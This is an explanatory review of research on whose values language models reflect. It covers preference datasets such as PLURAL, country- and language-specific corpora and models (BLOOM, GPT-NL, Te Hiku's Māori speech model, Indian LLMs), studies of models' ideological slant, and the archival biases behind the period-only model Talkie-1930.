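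In one record, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred answer advises against it and recommends official channels. Agarwal and colleagues report that the dataset has about 500,000 such records, but five requests for each of 41 groups of questions, repeated for 2,000 people, would make 410,000.

To check whether the conversion had kept the differences between countries, the researchers trained a simple program to predict which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89.4% of the time when given the original survey answers and 78.0% when given the generated text, compared with 20% for random guessing.

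The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each country (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe). They tested the models against a different study, GLOBE, which had surveyed middle managers in 62 societies to measure nine cultural dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy and competition. Each model responded to 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored its responses from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. The error is the average distance between the model's scores and the country's GLOBE scores.

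Training reduced this error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India), compared with the original model. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3%. The team also trained two Qwen models for Brazil, which they considered a stricter test because its profile is further from the global average than India's. Training reduced the error of these models by only 6.7% and 6.0%.

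### Did the models become more different?

The five trained models ended up very similar. The real countries' profiles were 0.494 points apart on average, but the models' were only 0.089 apart, so the models preserved about 18% of the variation between countries. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, without DPO, preserved up to 30%, which suggests that some of the loss comes from the training method rather than the data.

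This also affects how to read the improvement for India, where the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943. Take a model trained for another country that is 0.089 points away from the Indian model. Its error for India could be no more than

0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032

It would therefore achieve at least three quarters of the Indian model's improvement without any Indian data. Most of the change seems to be a shift shared by all the models, away from Llama's original profile. Scoring each model against the other four countries would be a useful further test.

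Agarwal and colleagues also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare pairs of answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and choose the one "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. People chose the PLURAL model's answer over the original model's with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the Brazilian result was not statistically significant. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the probabilities were 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil, and only the Indian result was significant.

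These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how noticeable the difference would be in ordinary use, because the team chose 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most. The Indian and Brazilian participants were also mostly young men, who may see their country's values differently from older women.

### Whose ratings, and what to do when they conflict

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, compared groups within countries. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform, and aimed for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity and political views. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness:

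1,095 × 5 × 5 = 27,375 ratings

The answers came from a model without safety filters so that raters would see some bad ones. People who rated the same answer disagreed in about 85% of cases. After accounting for other characteristics, Ali and colleagues found that men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants gave higher ratings than white participants did.

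The team then trained seven models on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness by about 5 points.

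The ratings therefore changed the models slightly. It is less clear whether any group got a model that suited it better, because GPT-4o-mini evaluated every model by one standard of emotional awareness, which may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. Researchers would need to ask Black users whether a model trained on Black participants' ratings is better for them.

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways to handle conflicting ratings of the same answer. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with an untrained model, so a more negative number means the writing was less toxic.

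| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen without regard to the others | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking a majority vote did. Suppose three people rate an answer's toxicity as 1, 1 and 5, where 5 is very toxic. A majority vote records 1 and discards the 5. The average is 2.3, which rounds to 2, so the third person's objection still has some effect.

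Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, and the difference was not significant. The results are good evidence against majority votes, but not for keeping individual ratings instead of an average. Requiring full agreement probably did so badly partly because it left few examples to train on. Lower toxicity doesn't guarantee pluralism, since a model could become more polite to everyone without representing any minority's views. Representing those views still requires individual records, because an average doesn't show who objected.

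### Is a country a perspective?

Both PLURAL and Community Alignment recruited people by country, and critics doubt that nationality is a good stand-in for culture. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) looked at the limitations that researchers admitted in 57 papers on culture and language technology. In 36% of the papers, researchers used nationality to define a culture, and in 28% they acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group.

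The survey by Zhang and colleagues supports this criticism. On everyday requests, people's values varied widely within each country, but the two dimensions accounted for little of the difference between countries. A model that perfectly matched the average Indian would still give many Indians answers they didn't like.

Agarwal and colleagues accept that national averages are only one possible target. Their dataset keeps each person's answers and demographic details, and the generated text varies within countries about as much as the survey answers do. But finer groups soon contain too few people. Two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education make 24 groups, so a country's 100 people average only about four per group. The full survey would provide more people for each group.

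In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to capture the variety of opinions within demographic groups without collecting more data or retraining a model. They have a model write several perspectives for each group, then combine them to estimate a population's opinions. Across four models, this reduced the distance between the estimates and real opinion data by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with an earlier method. However, the perspectives come from how the model represents each group.

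Researchers could also form groups from people's judgments instead of deciding on them in advance. Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for cultural categories in the data, and Community Alignment would suit this because it has many choices from each person. A researcher might find, for example, that religious Brazilians and religious Indians choose more similar answers than religious and secular Brazilians do.

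### Who wrote the answers?

PLURAL is meant to correct the values of language models, but language models wrote its text. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the survey determines the position each answer must take. They read 50 records and found that 98% were faithful to the person's survey answers, with occasional mistakes such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. They also generated Indian data from invented personas without survey answers. With about 5,000 records of each kind, PLURAL reduced the error for India by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for the persona data, so the real survey answers added something the models did not supply on their own.

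This is a good reply for positions, but the survey doesn't record why someone opposes unofficial strikes, so the model has to invent the reasons. A Zimbabwean miner and an American chatbot could both advise against a strike for very different reasons, and PLURAL would contain the chatbot's. All its text is also in English. The dataset therefore captures some of a group's beliefs, but little of the associations and style that also make up a perspective.

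Community Alignment has a milder form of the same problem. People wrote many of the prompts, but they could choose only among four answers that a model had written. The explanations in their own words are valuable because annotators could say what they wanted even if none of the four answers provided it.

### A group's outlook or a stereotype of it?

Zhou and colleagues make the deeper criticism that datasets of statements like "people in this group believe this" record stereotypes, even if many of them are true. For example, Americans in the Midwest often call a fizzy drink "pop" where others say "soda". A Midwesterner's use of the word is evidence of where they come from, but an online comment that Midwesterners say "pop" is evidence of what its writer believes about them.

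Such datasets also miss the things people in a group do that nobody remarks on, and they can preserve outdated impressions. For example, people still describe Pittsburgh in terms that date from its immigrant factory workers, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

PLURAL largely avoids this problem in its survey data, because people answered for themselves, but the problem returns in the human evaluation, where the team asked participants which answer was typical of a country. A person can recognise a national stereotype without sharing it. One Japanese participant wrote that Japanese society values harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. Agarwal and colleagues defend the question by saying that their samples were too small to estimate a population's values from personal opinions. They also asked participants which answer was closer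 to their own values, but they don't report the results, which would help show whether participants' choices reflected their own values or a stereotype.

As with Nelson's narratives, the remedy is to use a group's own writing. A model trained on letters by Midwesterners would also pick up habits that nobody thought to mention. Preference datasets can't replace that kind of evidence, but if researchers ask people who have left little writing behind for their preferences, the datasets can include them.

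For products, Zhou and colleagues recommend localisation, a more modest goal than cultural understanding. Developers would decide what a system is for and who will use it, then adapt it to the differences that matter for that task. In a health chatbot, for instance, users' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality.

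## Do models built in other countries and languages carry other values?

Preference datasets adjust a pretrained model, usually one trained on mostly English text. Some public bodies, research groups and communities have gone further and built their own corpora and models. But a model can generate text in another language without reflecting the values of the people who speak that language.

### Choosing texts for BLOOM and GPT-NL

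BigScience, an open research collaboration, built the multilingual model BLOOM in 2022. More than 1,200 people registered for the project, and a French public grant provided the computing. Le Scao and colleagues explain that the team started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. Any three or more participants fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing. Participants listed 252 sources, with at least 21 for each category of language.

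Fluent speakers also set the filters for each language. The filters targeted spam and broken text, while the people who chose the sources made the decisions about content. This reduced the risk of a crude word list removing much of a dialect, as happened with C4. The team asked some publishers for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept the sources separate until late in the process. It could redistribute only 223 of the corpus's 498 datasets because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original owners.

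Even so, 38% of the corpus came from Common Crawl, partly because such a large model needed more text than the participants had gathered. English made up about 30% of the corpus, compared with over 93% for GPT-3. But 21 African languages of the Niger-Congo family, including Swahili and Yoruba, together made up only about 0.03%. There was about 2,000 times as much English as Swahili, and all the text in Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, would fit in a short novel. Speakers can choose better sources for their language, but only from text that has been written down and digitised.

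The Dutch project GPT-NL chose its texts mainly by legal permission. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, cautiously assume that a model may legally be an adaptation of its training texts. They therefore exclude works whose licences forbid adaptations or commercial use, and works such as Wikipedia whose licences require adaptations to be shared on the same terms. They also leave out Reddit because of its offensive and discriminatory content, and use only Common Crawl pages that carry a clear open licence.

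To replace some of this material, the team worked with Dutch archives, which contributed texts at least 100 years old, and crawled websites whose owners had agreed. It also turned entries from Wikidata, an open database of facts, into Dutch sentences and had a language model reword them. Finally, it machine-translated English and Spanish YouTube transcripts into Dutch.

These rules respect copyright, but they also affect whose perspective gets into the corpus. Dutch people chatting on Reddit are missing, while English speakers on YouTube are present in Dutch translation. The public corpus has about 36 billion tokens of new Dutch text, 207 billion of English, 232 billion of computer code and 48 billion of German and Danish:

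36 / (36 + 207 + 232 + 48) ≈ 0.07

Only about 7% of the corpus that the GPT-NL team calls "Dutch-first" is in Dutch, although the model also learns from a separate collection that rights-holders licensed to the project. The team wanted a lawful model that would work well in Dutch and interpret information from outside databases. The corpus suits that purpose but gives little reason to expect distinctively Dutch values.

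### Adding a perspective and taking one

Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation in the far north of New Zealand, built speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language, from recordings it asked people to contribute. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, giving Te Hiku more than 300 hours of labelled speech. The system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

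Te Hiku Media collected the speech under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word for guardianship. The licence allows Te Hiku to use the data only to benefit Māori people. Under a version for Kaituhi, a service that processes recordings, whoever submits data remains its guardian and can let others use it to improve the service if this follows tikanga, or Māori custom.

This arrangement shows the difference between adding a perspective and taking it. Developers add a perspective when the people who hold it agree to take part and have a say in what goes into the corpus and who may use the model, whereas copying people's words without asking is taking it. Both approaches could produce corpora with the same sentences and equally accurate models, so no test of a finished model can show which one the developers used.

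Te Hiku's main example of data being taken is Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recognition model. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* lists an essay in which Te Hiku evaluated Whisper and called it "another case study in Colonisation". Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku puts the general point more strongly in an article on the 1619 Education site: "Data is the last frontier of colonization." The Māori technologist Amber Craig makes a similar argument in Hill (2026), *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*. Craig describes information as a living taonga, or treasure, which people should look after instead of owning, and warns that its value will leave Māori communities if they keep handing it to technology companies.

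Te Hiku objects to outsiders controlling Māori data, but not to modelling the language. Mahelona (2022) explains in the slides for a talk, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, that big technology companies did not yet see an economic opportunity in Māori, so Te Hiku had to build its own models. Refusing outside use made the project easier to defend to the people who gave their voices. Māori families now use Te Hiku's online services to hear interviews and learn pronunciation, as The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes.

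A separate project took the same approach to a single voice. Telkom University's article describes a text-to-speech model based on a Māori speaker named Katipa. The researcher, Keegan, is discussing the model's guardianship with Katipa's three iwi, or tribes, instead of releasing it to the public. This partly answers the difficult question of who has the right to speak for a community in a community licence, because three named iwi can decide more easily than "the Māori" as a whole, though their members may still disagree.

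Community control makes comparative research harder, since outsiders need the guardians' permission to study a model and may not get it. Te Hiku's system only turns speech into text, so it can't show whether a Māori language model would have different values. It could, however, help produce transcripts for a future language model, on terms the community sets.

### Do a model's judgments depend on who made it?

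Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 chat models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* later published the study. The team avoided asking models for their opinions, because the answers to such questions can change with small differences in wording. It used two steps instead:

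1. Each model described 3,991 political figures, in response to a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden."
2. In a new conversation, the same model read its own description and rated what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.

Buyl and colleagues repeated this in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. They labelled the political figures with 61 tags for causes the figures supported or opposed, then averaged each model's ratings for each tag. The sets of ratings differed mainly on progressive pluralism versus conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation.

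American models answering in English gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from Arab countries stood out most, giving relatively low ratings to people associated with equality, human rights and minority groups.

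The comparison between American and Chinese models changes both the maker and the language. But Buyl and colleagues also found differences between models from the same country in the same language. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok to people who stood for national sovereignty and central authority. In Chinese, Alibaba's model was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's favoured economic planning. The team chose these pairs because their positions were far apart, so two models from the same country would usually differ less. Neither nationality nor the language of the question can explain these gaps, so they must come from the companies' choices about training data or later adjustments.

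One weakness of the method is that each model rated its own descriptions. If one model treats the word "activist" as praise and another as neutral, they could give different ratings to identical text. Buyl and colleagues subtracted group averages, which corrects for a model's general tendency to rate highly but not for this problem. Using one model to rate all the descriptions would make the ratings more comparable, although that model would have its own biases.

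A newer model's country of origin may also be a poor guide to its values. The investor Tunguz describes a test in which *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 models. The models were spread widely across a map of values, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were close together.

Buyl and colleagues would rather governments prevent monopolies and require companies to be open about their choices than force models to be neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is. In an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, compares this approach to protecting a free press. Their position is close to Underwood's case for many one-sided models, but most people who ask a chatbot about a politician will read only one answer.

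### Does asking in another language remove a Western slant?

If language affects a model's judgments, people outside the West might get more suitable answers by asking in their own language. To test this, researchers first need to measure how far a model's answers lean toward Western values. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey 1,000 times each and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of mostly English-speaking and European countries. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

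Atari and colleagues also had a measure of cultural distance from the United States for 49 of the nations. The more culturally distant a nation was, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (r² = 0.49).

In follow-up experiments, the team used newer models and translated the questions into Spanish. Atari told MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that the results were largely unchanged. But Spanish isn't a very demanding test, because Spain is a Western country and there is plenty of Spanish text online.

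A later study, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), covered more languages but addressed a different question. It compared models' estimates of the moral values of people in 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones.

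The team, which included Atari, then surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language. It questioned both people and models in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and the models still underestimated non-Western values. This is good evidence that using the local language doesn't fix how models describe other people's values. It is weaker evidence about the values in a model's own answers, because a model could answer like a typical Dutch person and still describe Egyptians accurately.

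These results are compatible with the finding by Buyl and colleagues that language matters, because answers can change with the language without getting closer to what its speakers think. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral judgments in several languages with survey data. The judgments varied by language but didn't preserve the differences between countries, and they matched Western countries best.

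One possible explanation is that the language of a prompt works like a rough provenance label, making the model draw more on what it learned from text in that language. This helps only if the text expresses local perspectives. A Hindi prompt can't bring out Indian values if most of the relevant Hindi text was translated from American English.

### Do regional models match local values better?

Developers in several countries have built models for local users, and India has enough of them for a systematic test. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compares six Indian models with six general ones. The researchers first placed the models on the World Values Survey's map of values, using ten questions and 100 answers to each. When they asked the questions in English with no special instructions, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any Indian model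 was.

They then took 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and measured which country's answers each model resembled more:

tilt = [sim(model, India) − sim(model, US)] / [1 − sim(India, US)]

Here sim is the similarity between two distributions of answers, which is 1 when they are identical. The denominator is the largest tilt possible on that question, so the result ranges from −1 (as American as possible) to +1 (as Indian as possible). If the two countries have a similarity of 0.6, and a model has a similarity of 0.5 to India and 0.6 to the United States, its tilt is (0.5 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = −0.25.

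No model had a statistically significant tilt towards India. Sarvam-M, one of the strongest Indian models, had an average tilt of −0.22. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern their country, about 30% of Indians said it would be very good and 17% very bad, compared with 4% and 63% of Americans. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, which is closer to the American answers but much more one-sided than either population's. The tilt may therefore come partly from training that exaggerates a majority answer, as preference training can, and not only from an American perspective.

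Asking in Hindi made little difference on these questions. On the map of values, translating the questions moved the Indian models about 18% closer to India, but it also moved them closer to the United States, so the shift does not seem specific to India.

Several of the Indian models are fine-tuned versions of general models, so Agarwal and colleagues could check what the fine-tuning changed. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions about each country's customs that the models answered correctly before and after fine-tuning.

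| General model → Indian model | Questions about India (%) | Questions about the US (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

Only Aryabhatta improved on knowledge of India, by just 3 points. On questions that required applying Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M scored 35%, down from 61% for the Mistral model it was built from. For example, Sarvam-M accepted passing the salt with the left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful, while the Mistral model answered correctly.

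Many of the Indian developers started from raw pretrained models, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the resulting models with versions that the original companies had tuned to follow instructions. Some of the losses could therefore come from weaker instruction tuning. There were also only 46 questions about Indian customs and 29 about Indian etiquette. But neither problem would hide a large gain in knowledge of India, which the Indian models were supposed to provide.

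Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write short pieces, some with automatic suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to those Indians wrote without AI than essays written with GPT-4o were. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, and it suggested a barbecue to one participant writing about India's Independence Day. When the researchers told it that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but it still used phrases such as "spices that tell a story", which sound like a tourist brochure.

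### Separating the causes

These results don't refute the case for more corpora, because most of the Indian models had little new Indian text to learn from. Agarwal and colleagues found from the models' technical reports that Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra relied on instructions machine-translated from English. One of the few native sources was a set of about 6,000 Hindi how-to articles. A model can learn to write Hindi from a small amount of translated text without learning much about India.

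Agarwal and colleagues therefore suspect that the balance of the training data is the main problem, but they did not test this by training models on different data. Krutrim-2 complicates a simple version of their explanation, because it leaned towards American opinion even though an Indian company seems to have pretrained it from scratch. But the company's nationality doesn't show where the training text came from.

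At least four things could give a model its values, and most of these studies change several at once:

- **The language of the text.** Buyl and colleagues changed the language of the question while keeping the model the same. This shows that language matters, but not whether the cause is the language itself or the places its texts come from.
- **The origin of the text.** English news can come from Kenya, and Hindi text can come from California. MAPLE's continent models are a useful comparison because they all learned from English and differed in where the news was published.
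- **Translation and model-written text.** Both can carry the assumptions of one country into the language of another, and GPT-NL's corpus contains some of each.
- **The maker's later adjustments.** Atari suspects that human feedback contributes to the Western slant, along with the training data. The difference between Gemini and Grok could come from either.

Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most companies don't publish enough about how they build their models. The layers that Murray-Rust and colleagues describe suggest how researchers could do it with models of their own. They could pretrain four small models of the same design, each on the same amount of text:

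| | In Hindi | In English |
|---|---|---|
| **Indian writers** | Original Hindi text | The same text, translated |
| **American writers** | Translated text | The same text in the original English |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of where the text came from, and comparing the columns would show the effect of language. For example, if the two Hindi models had different values, the cause would be the writers, not the language. Researchers could measure the models' values before any fine-tuning, then give all four the same instruction training and measure again to see how much of the difference remained.

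Translation could blur the results, because a translator's choices also reflect a perspective. The experiment would not need a huge corpus, since Fittschen's team trained each of its period models on 10 million tokens, far less than the roughly 25 gigabytes of Hindi in BLOOM's corpus. It would be harder to find out how much of that Hindi was translated from English.

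## What if the additional corpus is itself biased?

Every corpus that researchers add will have its own skew. Underwood's proposal allows for this, since it compares one-sided models with one another. But a model has to be one-sided in the way its label suggests, and a model labelled "1930" may instead represent the English books that a few large libraries kept. This mismatch matters less to a historian comparing two models than to a psychologist who wants a model to answer in place of people who have died.

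### Losses on the way into a corpus

A model can learn from an old text only if a publisher printed it, a library kept it, and someone later scanned it and converted the scans to text. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) point out in *The Archive is Not a Toy* that much writing was never printed, much of what was printed is still not digitised, and most digitised handwriting has not been transcribed.

Small preferences at each stage multiply. Suppose a country has as many labourers as gentlemen, and gentlemen's words are twice as likely to get through each of the five stages. For every text by a labourer, the corpus will contain

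2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

texts by gentlemen. Labourers then supply only about 3% of the corpus, although no single stage favoured gentlemen by more than two to one.

A researcher could give the labourers' texts more weight, but that would not correct for selection among the labourers themselves. Suppose 30% of their letters to a newspaper supported strikes, and the editor printed one in 50 of those letters and one in ten of the others. The share of printed letters that supported strikes would be

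(0.3 × 0.02) / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08

A model trained on the printed letters would learn this 8%, however heavily the researcher weighted them. It would be a very inaccurate stand-in for labourers.

Comparisons can remain accurate despite this kind of selection. The editor's preference multiplied the odds of support by 0.02/0.1, or 0.2, reducing them from 0.43 in the letters received to 0.086 in print. Suppose that fifty years later 60% of the letters received supported strikes and editors had the same preference. The odds would be 1.5 in the letters received and 0.3 in print, so about 23% of the printed letters would support strikes. Both printed percentages are far too low, but the odds increased by a factor of 3.5 in both the letters received and the printed ones. Two models, one for each date, could recover that change.

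The comparison fails if the selection changed. If support stayed at 30% but later, more tolerant editors printed one in 20 of the letters in favour of strikes, support in print would rise from 8% to about 18%. Bode objected to counting women novelists in library collections for a similar reason. Researchers can't tell from the printed letters alone whether opinion or selection changed, so they need outside evidence, such as editors' correspondence or a library's purchasing records.

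People who build models trained only on texts from one period accept that archives are selective. Göttlich and colleagues describe such models as "algorithmic condensations of historically contingent archives" that may reproduce colonial and other hierarchies.

### The criticism of Talkie-1930

In their essay about Talkie-1930, Polay and colleagues, three doctoral students in history and computer science, argue that its developers relied on sources that were easy to find and ready to use, such as Harvard's digitised books and the Internet Archive, instead of building a corpus with diverse perspectives. The sources all seem to be printed and in English, and most of the writers were probably elite white men. Outsiders could not verify this when the essay appeared in July 2026 because the developers had not released the training data.

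Five months before Talkie's release, Farr met two of its developers, expecting to discuss tools for transcribing archives. She asked what the corpus would include or exclude, and how the team would acknowledge the gaps. By her account, the developers treated these questions as outside their scope, and their announcement later mentioned the problems only as limitations and future directions.

The team has given reasons for some of its choices. David Duvenaud, one of the developers, told the podcast *Hard Fork* that 1930 is the latest date with "almost zero legal headaches". Levine and colleagues write that they kept mainly to English because checking the data requires deep familiarity with the documents, and they are native English speakers. They call adding other languages a high priority, partly to increase the diversity of perspectives. Willison (2026) quotes Levine promising in April to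 publish more about the corpus and to try to share the data, or at least scripts to reproduce it. The team had therefore accepted part of the criticism before the essay came out.

These reasons explain the cutoff and the language, but not how the team chose among English texts from before 1931 or why it released the model without listing the ones it used. But Polay and colleagues concede that the sources for anything close to a full archive don't exist in machine-readable form. No team could have trained on them, so it seems unfair to blame the developers for every gap. It is fairer to blame them for their tagline, "an LM from 1930", which suggests a typical voice of that year. "A model of English print before 1931" would have been accurate.

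For research, the missing list of sources is the most serious of these problems. A historian who compared Talkie with a model of earlier text couldn't tell whether a difference came from a change in what people wrote or in what the developers collected. Researchers can still compare Talkie with the twin that its developers trained on web text. A difference would show that the training text matters, but not which part of it.

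### Bigoted answers and a chat window

When Polay and colleagues asked Talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it answered that it would not and that Black and white people should be kept apart. They also quote an answer that a woman "is inferior to a man intellectually". They worry that a casual user will think people in 1930 broadly accepted this, when it was a view held largely by the white elite. Talkie can't settle how many people shared such a view. One answer shows only that the model can produce the view, not how likely the model is to produce it, let alone how common the view was.

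The developers did not train the model to avoid such answers. They described such training as putting "their thumb on the scale". Polay and colleagues reply that the choice of data had already tipped the scale. Training the bigotry out would make Talkie useless for studying racism in print, but the model is not a neutral record even with the bigotry left in.

After the release, the team added a second model that hides some messages as "potentially inappropriate", though readers can click a button to see them. Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the answer is probably incomplete and is at best a narrow perspective on the past. This seems better, because it corrects readers who take the answer as a full account of the past, without altering the model. The existing warning is about offensive content, which readers can usually recognize for themselves.

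The chat window also encourages people to treat the model as a person from 1930. On Reddit, users repeatedly tried to get Talkie to predict Hitler's rise. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, people rated the morality of the past before and after using a model, and the results suggest that such conversations affect what people believe. In the group that used Talkie, 61.2% thought beforehand that people today value being kind and honest less than people did 100 years ago, and 40.5% thought so afterwards. In the group that used a modern model, the share fell only from 53.8% to 50.4%.

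The researchers told participants about Talkie's training data and checked that they understood, yet many still changed their view of a whole population after about 20 minutes with a model trained on that population's printed texts. The change probably corrected a mistake in this case, but a corpus of sermons and obituaries might just as easily have shifted their views the other way.

This part of the criticism is an argument against releasing a period-only chatbot without a clear account of its sources, but it doesn't apply to a historian who measures probabilities in private and publishes the results with a description of the corpus.

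### What deliberate selection can repair

Developers can supplement what a library holds. The *Chronologic* team, for example, added under-represented writers, such as women and a formerly enslaved man, to its random draw of books. Its sources also include diaries, letters and trial records. The team aimed for as much diversity as possible, so it says the collection is "not a probability sample".

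A corpus can include diverse perspectives without representing them proportionally. If it includes a formerly enslaved man's autobiography, researchers can test whether a model captures his perspective, which they could not do without the book. But they can't use the book to estimate how many enslaved people shared that perspective. He was also unusual in having a published life story, so the available sources were already selective before anyone compiled the corpus.

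The *Chronologic* team accepts that published writing disproportionately reflects elite experience, and that a model claiming to represent people drawn at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different benchmark, which would be very hard to build. Their existing benchmark is also uneven over time, with only about a third of its questions covering the first 50 years of its century.

Historians can learn about people who left no writing. Polay and colleagues mention researchers who have traced the lives of enslaved people through colonial ledgers, and others who have pieced together Indigenous histories from oral tradition and passing details in colonial records. They add that an absence from the record is itself evidence, though interpreting it takes expertise. A historian asks, for instance, why a bookkeeper wrote down a price and no name. Adding the ledgers to a training corpus would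 not supply this interpretation, because a model that learns to predict the next word of a ledger learns how the bookkeeper wrote.

In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a post on Res Obscura, the historian Benjamin Breen suggests another way to include ordinary people. Researchers could use wills, parish registers and court testimony to describe a thousand plausible French peasants, artisans and priests of the late eighteenth century, then have a model simulate a debate among them on whether to overthrow the monarchy. Breen writes that this would show only a range of things that might have happened in 1789, not what did. Even that range would depend on the model's training data. An inventory can establish that a weaver owned two looms and a Bible, but the model would generate the weaver's opinion of the king based on what it had learned from other people's writing.

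Deliberate selection therefore helps most with comparison, because it gives researchers more perspectives to compare. It helps much less with simulating populations, which also requires those perspectives to be in the right proportions.

### Does a period have an outlook?

Even a complete archive of 1930 would contain people who disagreed about almost everything. Breen's tests for Res Obscura suggest that Talkie's answers do not reflect one place and time, although someone who asks it what people thought in 1930 assumes that they do. Breen, who tested Talkie before its release and advised its developers as a volunteer, asked 100 separate copies of the model what year it was. The median answer was around 1860, about 70 years before the cutoff. One answer named Buchanan as the current US president and Lincoln as his likely successor.

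Breen also asked 70 copies for their profession, age and home. They overwhelmingly answered as men, often living in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and "gentleman". These are the sort of people who published in the nineteenth century, but the answers don't measure the makeup of the corpus. A London physician could be a model's most likely answer even if most of its text came from American newspapers.

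Some of this probably comes from the later training. Talkie learned to hold a conversation partly from old etiquette manuals, including *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859). Breen thinks that these manuals made the chatbot more Victorian, while the underlying model contains a good deal of knowledge about the 1920s. This is plausible, but checking it would require repeating the test on the model without its conversational training. The apparent date also depends on the measure. This test makes Talkie seem too old, but *Chronologic* estimated the date of its prose from its style and found it slightly too modern for the years requested.

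A later experiment gives more reason to distrust a model's descriptions of itself. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen altered single neurons, the small units that make up the network, and asked Talkie "Who are you?" each time. The replies included an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. These replies don't reveal hidden characters, because strong alterations can push a model well outside its normal working range. Breen warns that a surprising first-person sentence is a lead to follow up, "not confirmation of a stable identity".

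Nelson and Einhorn argue more generally that texts from before 1931 come from different regions, classes and institutions and contain competing views. A cutoff date therefore doesn't give a model a coherent 1930 outlook, much less the outlook of any particular group at the time. Researchers have to test which perspectives a model represents, because they can't infer them from the date in its name.

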